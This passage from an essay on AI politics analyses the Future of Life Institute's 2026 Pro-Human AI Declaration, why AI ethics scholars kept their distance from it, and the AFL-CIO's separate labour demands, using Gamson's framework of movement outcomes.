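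The campaign against superintelligence did less to bring the two camps together. Its most detailed demands are in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute announced in March 2026 and which repeats the call for a prohibition. None of the leading ethics scholars appears to have helped write it, though much of the text could have come from them. The declaration demands labels on AI-generated content, legal liability for developers, honest descriptions of what AI systems can do, rights over personal data in training sets, and an end to AI companies' undue influence over the rules that govern them. Its preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, though the Stochastic Parrots authors had accused the institute of leaning toward such views in 2023.

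The declaration has no legal force, and the scholars have gained nothing from it so far. Mustafa Suleyman signed it even though he set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in 2025, which suggests that signing commits people to little. In Gamson's grid, the outcome is collapse when challengers gain neither acceptance nor advantages. If legislators adopted the rules on liability or labeling, the outcome would be preemption, Gamson's term for advantages without acceptance. Neither is co-optation, which requires someone to accept the critics first. The grid fits this case awkwardly, because Gamson's challengers generally wanted recognition, while Bender and Hanna don't want these partners at all.

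By staying out, the scholars avoid endorsing claims they reject, but they also let others decide which present harms the declaration lists. None of its principles mentions discrimination, pollution or the people who label data. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, instead endorsed the spirit of the declaration in a separate statement, published on the same page, and added eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights and protection of workers' civil rights. It also warned against conceding that the adoption of AI is inevitable. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had given the same warning three years earlier.
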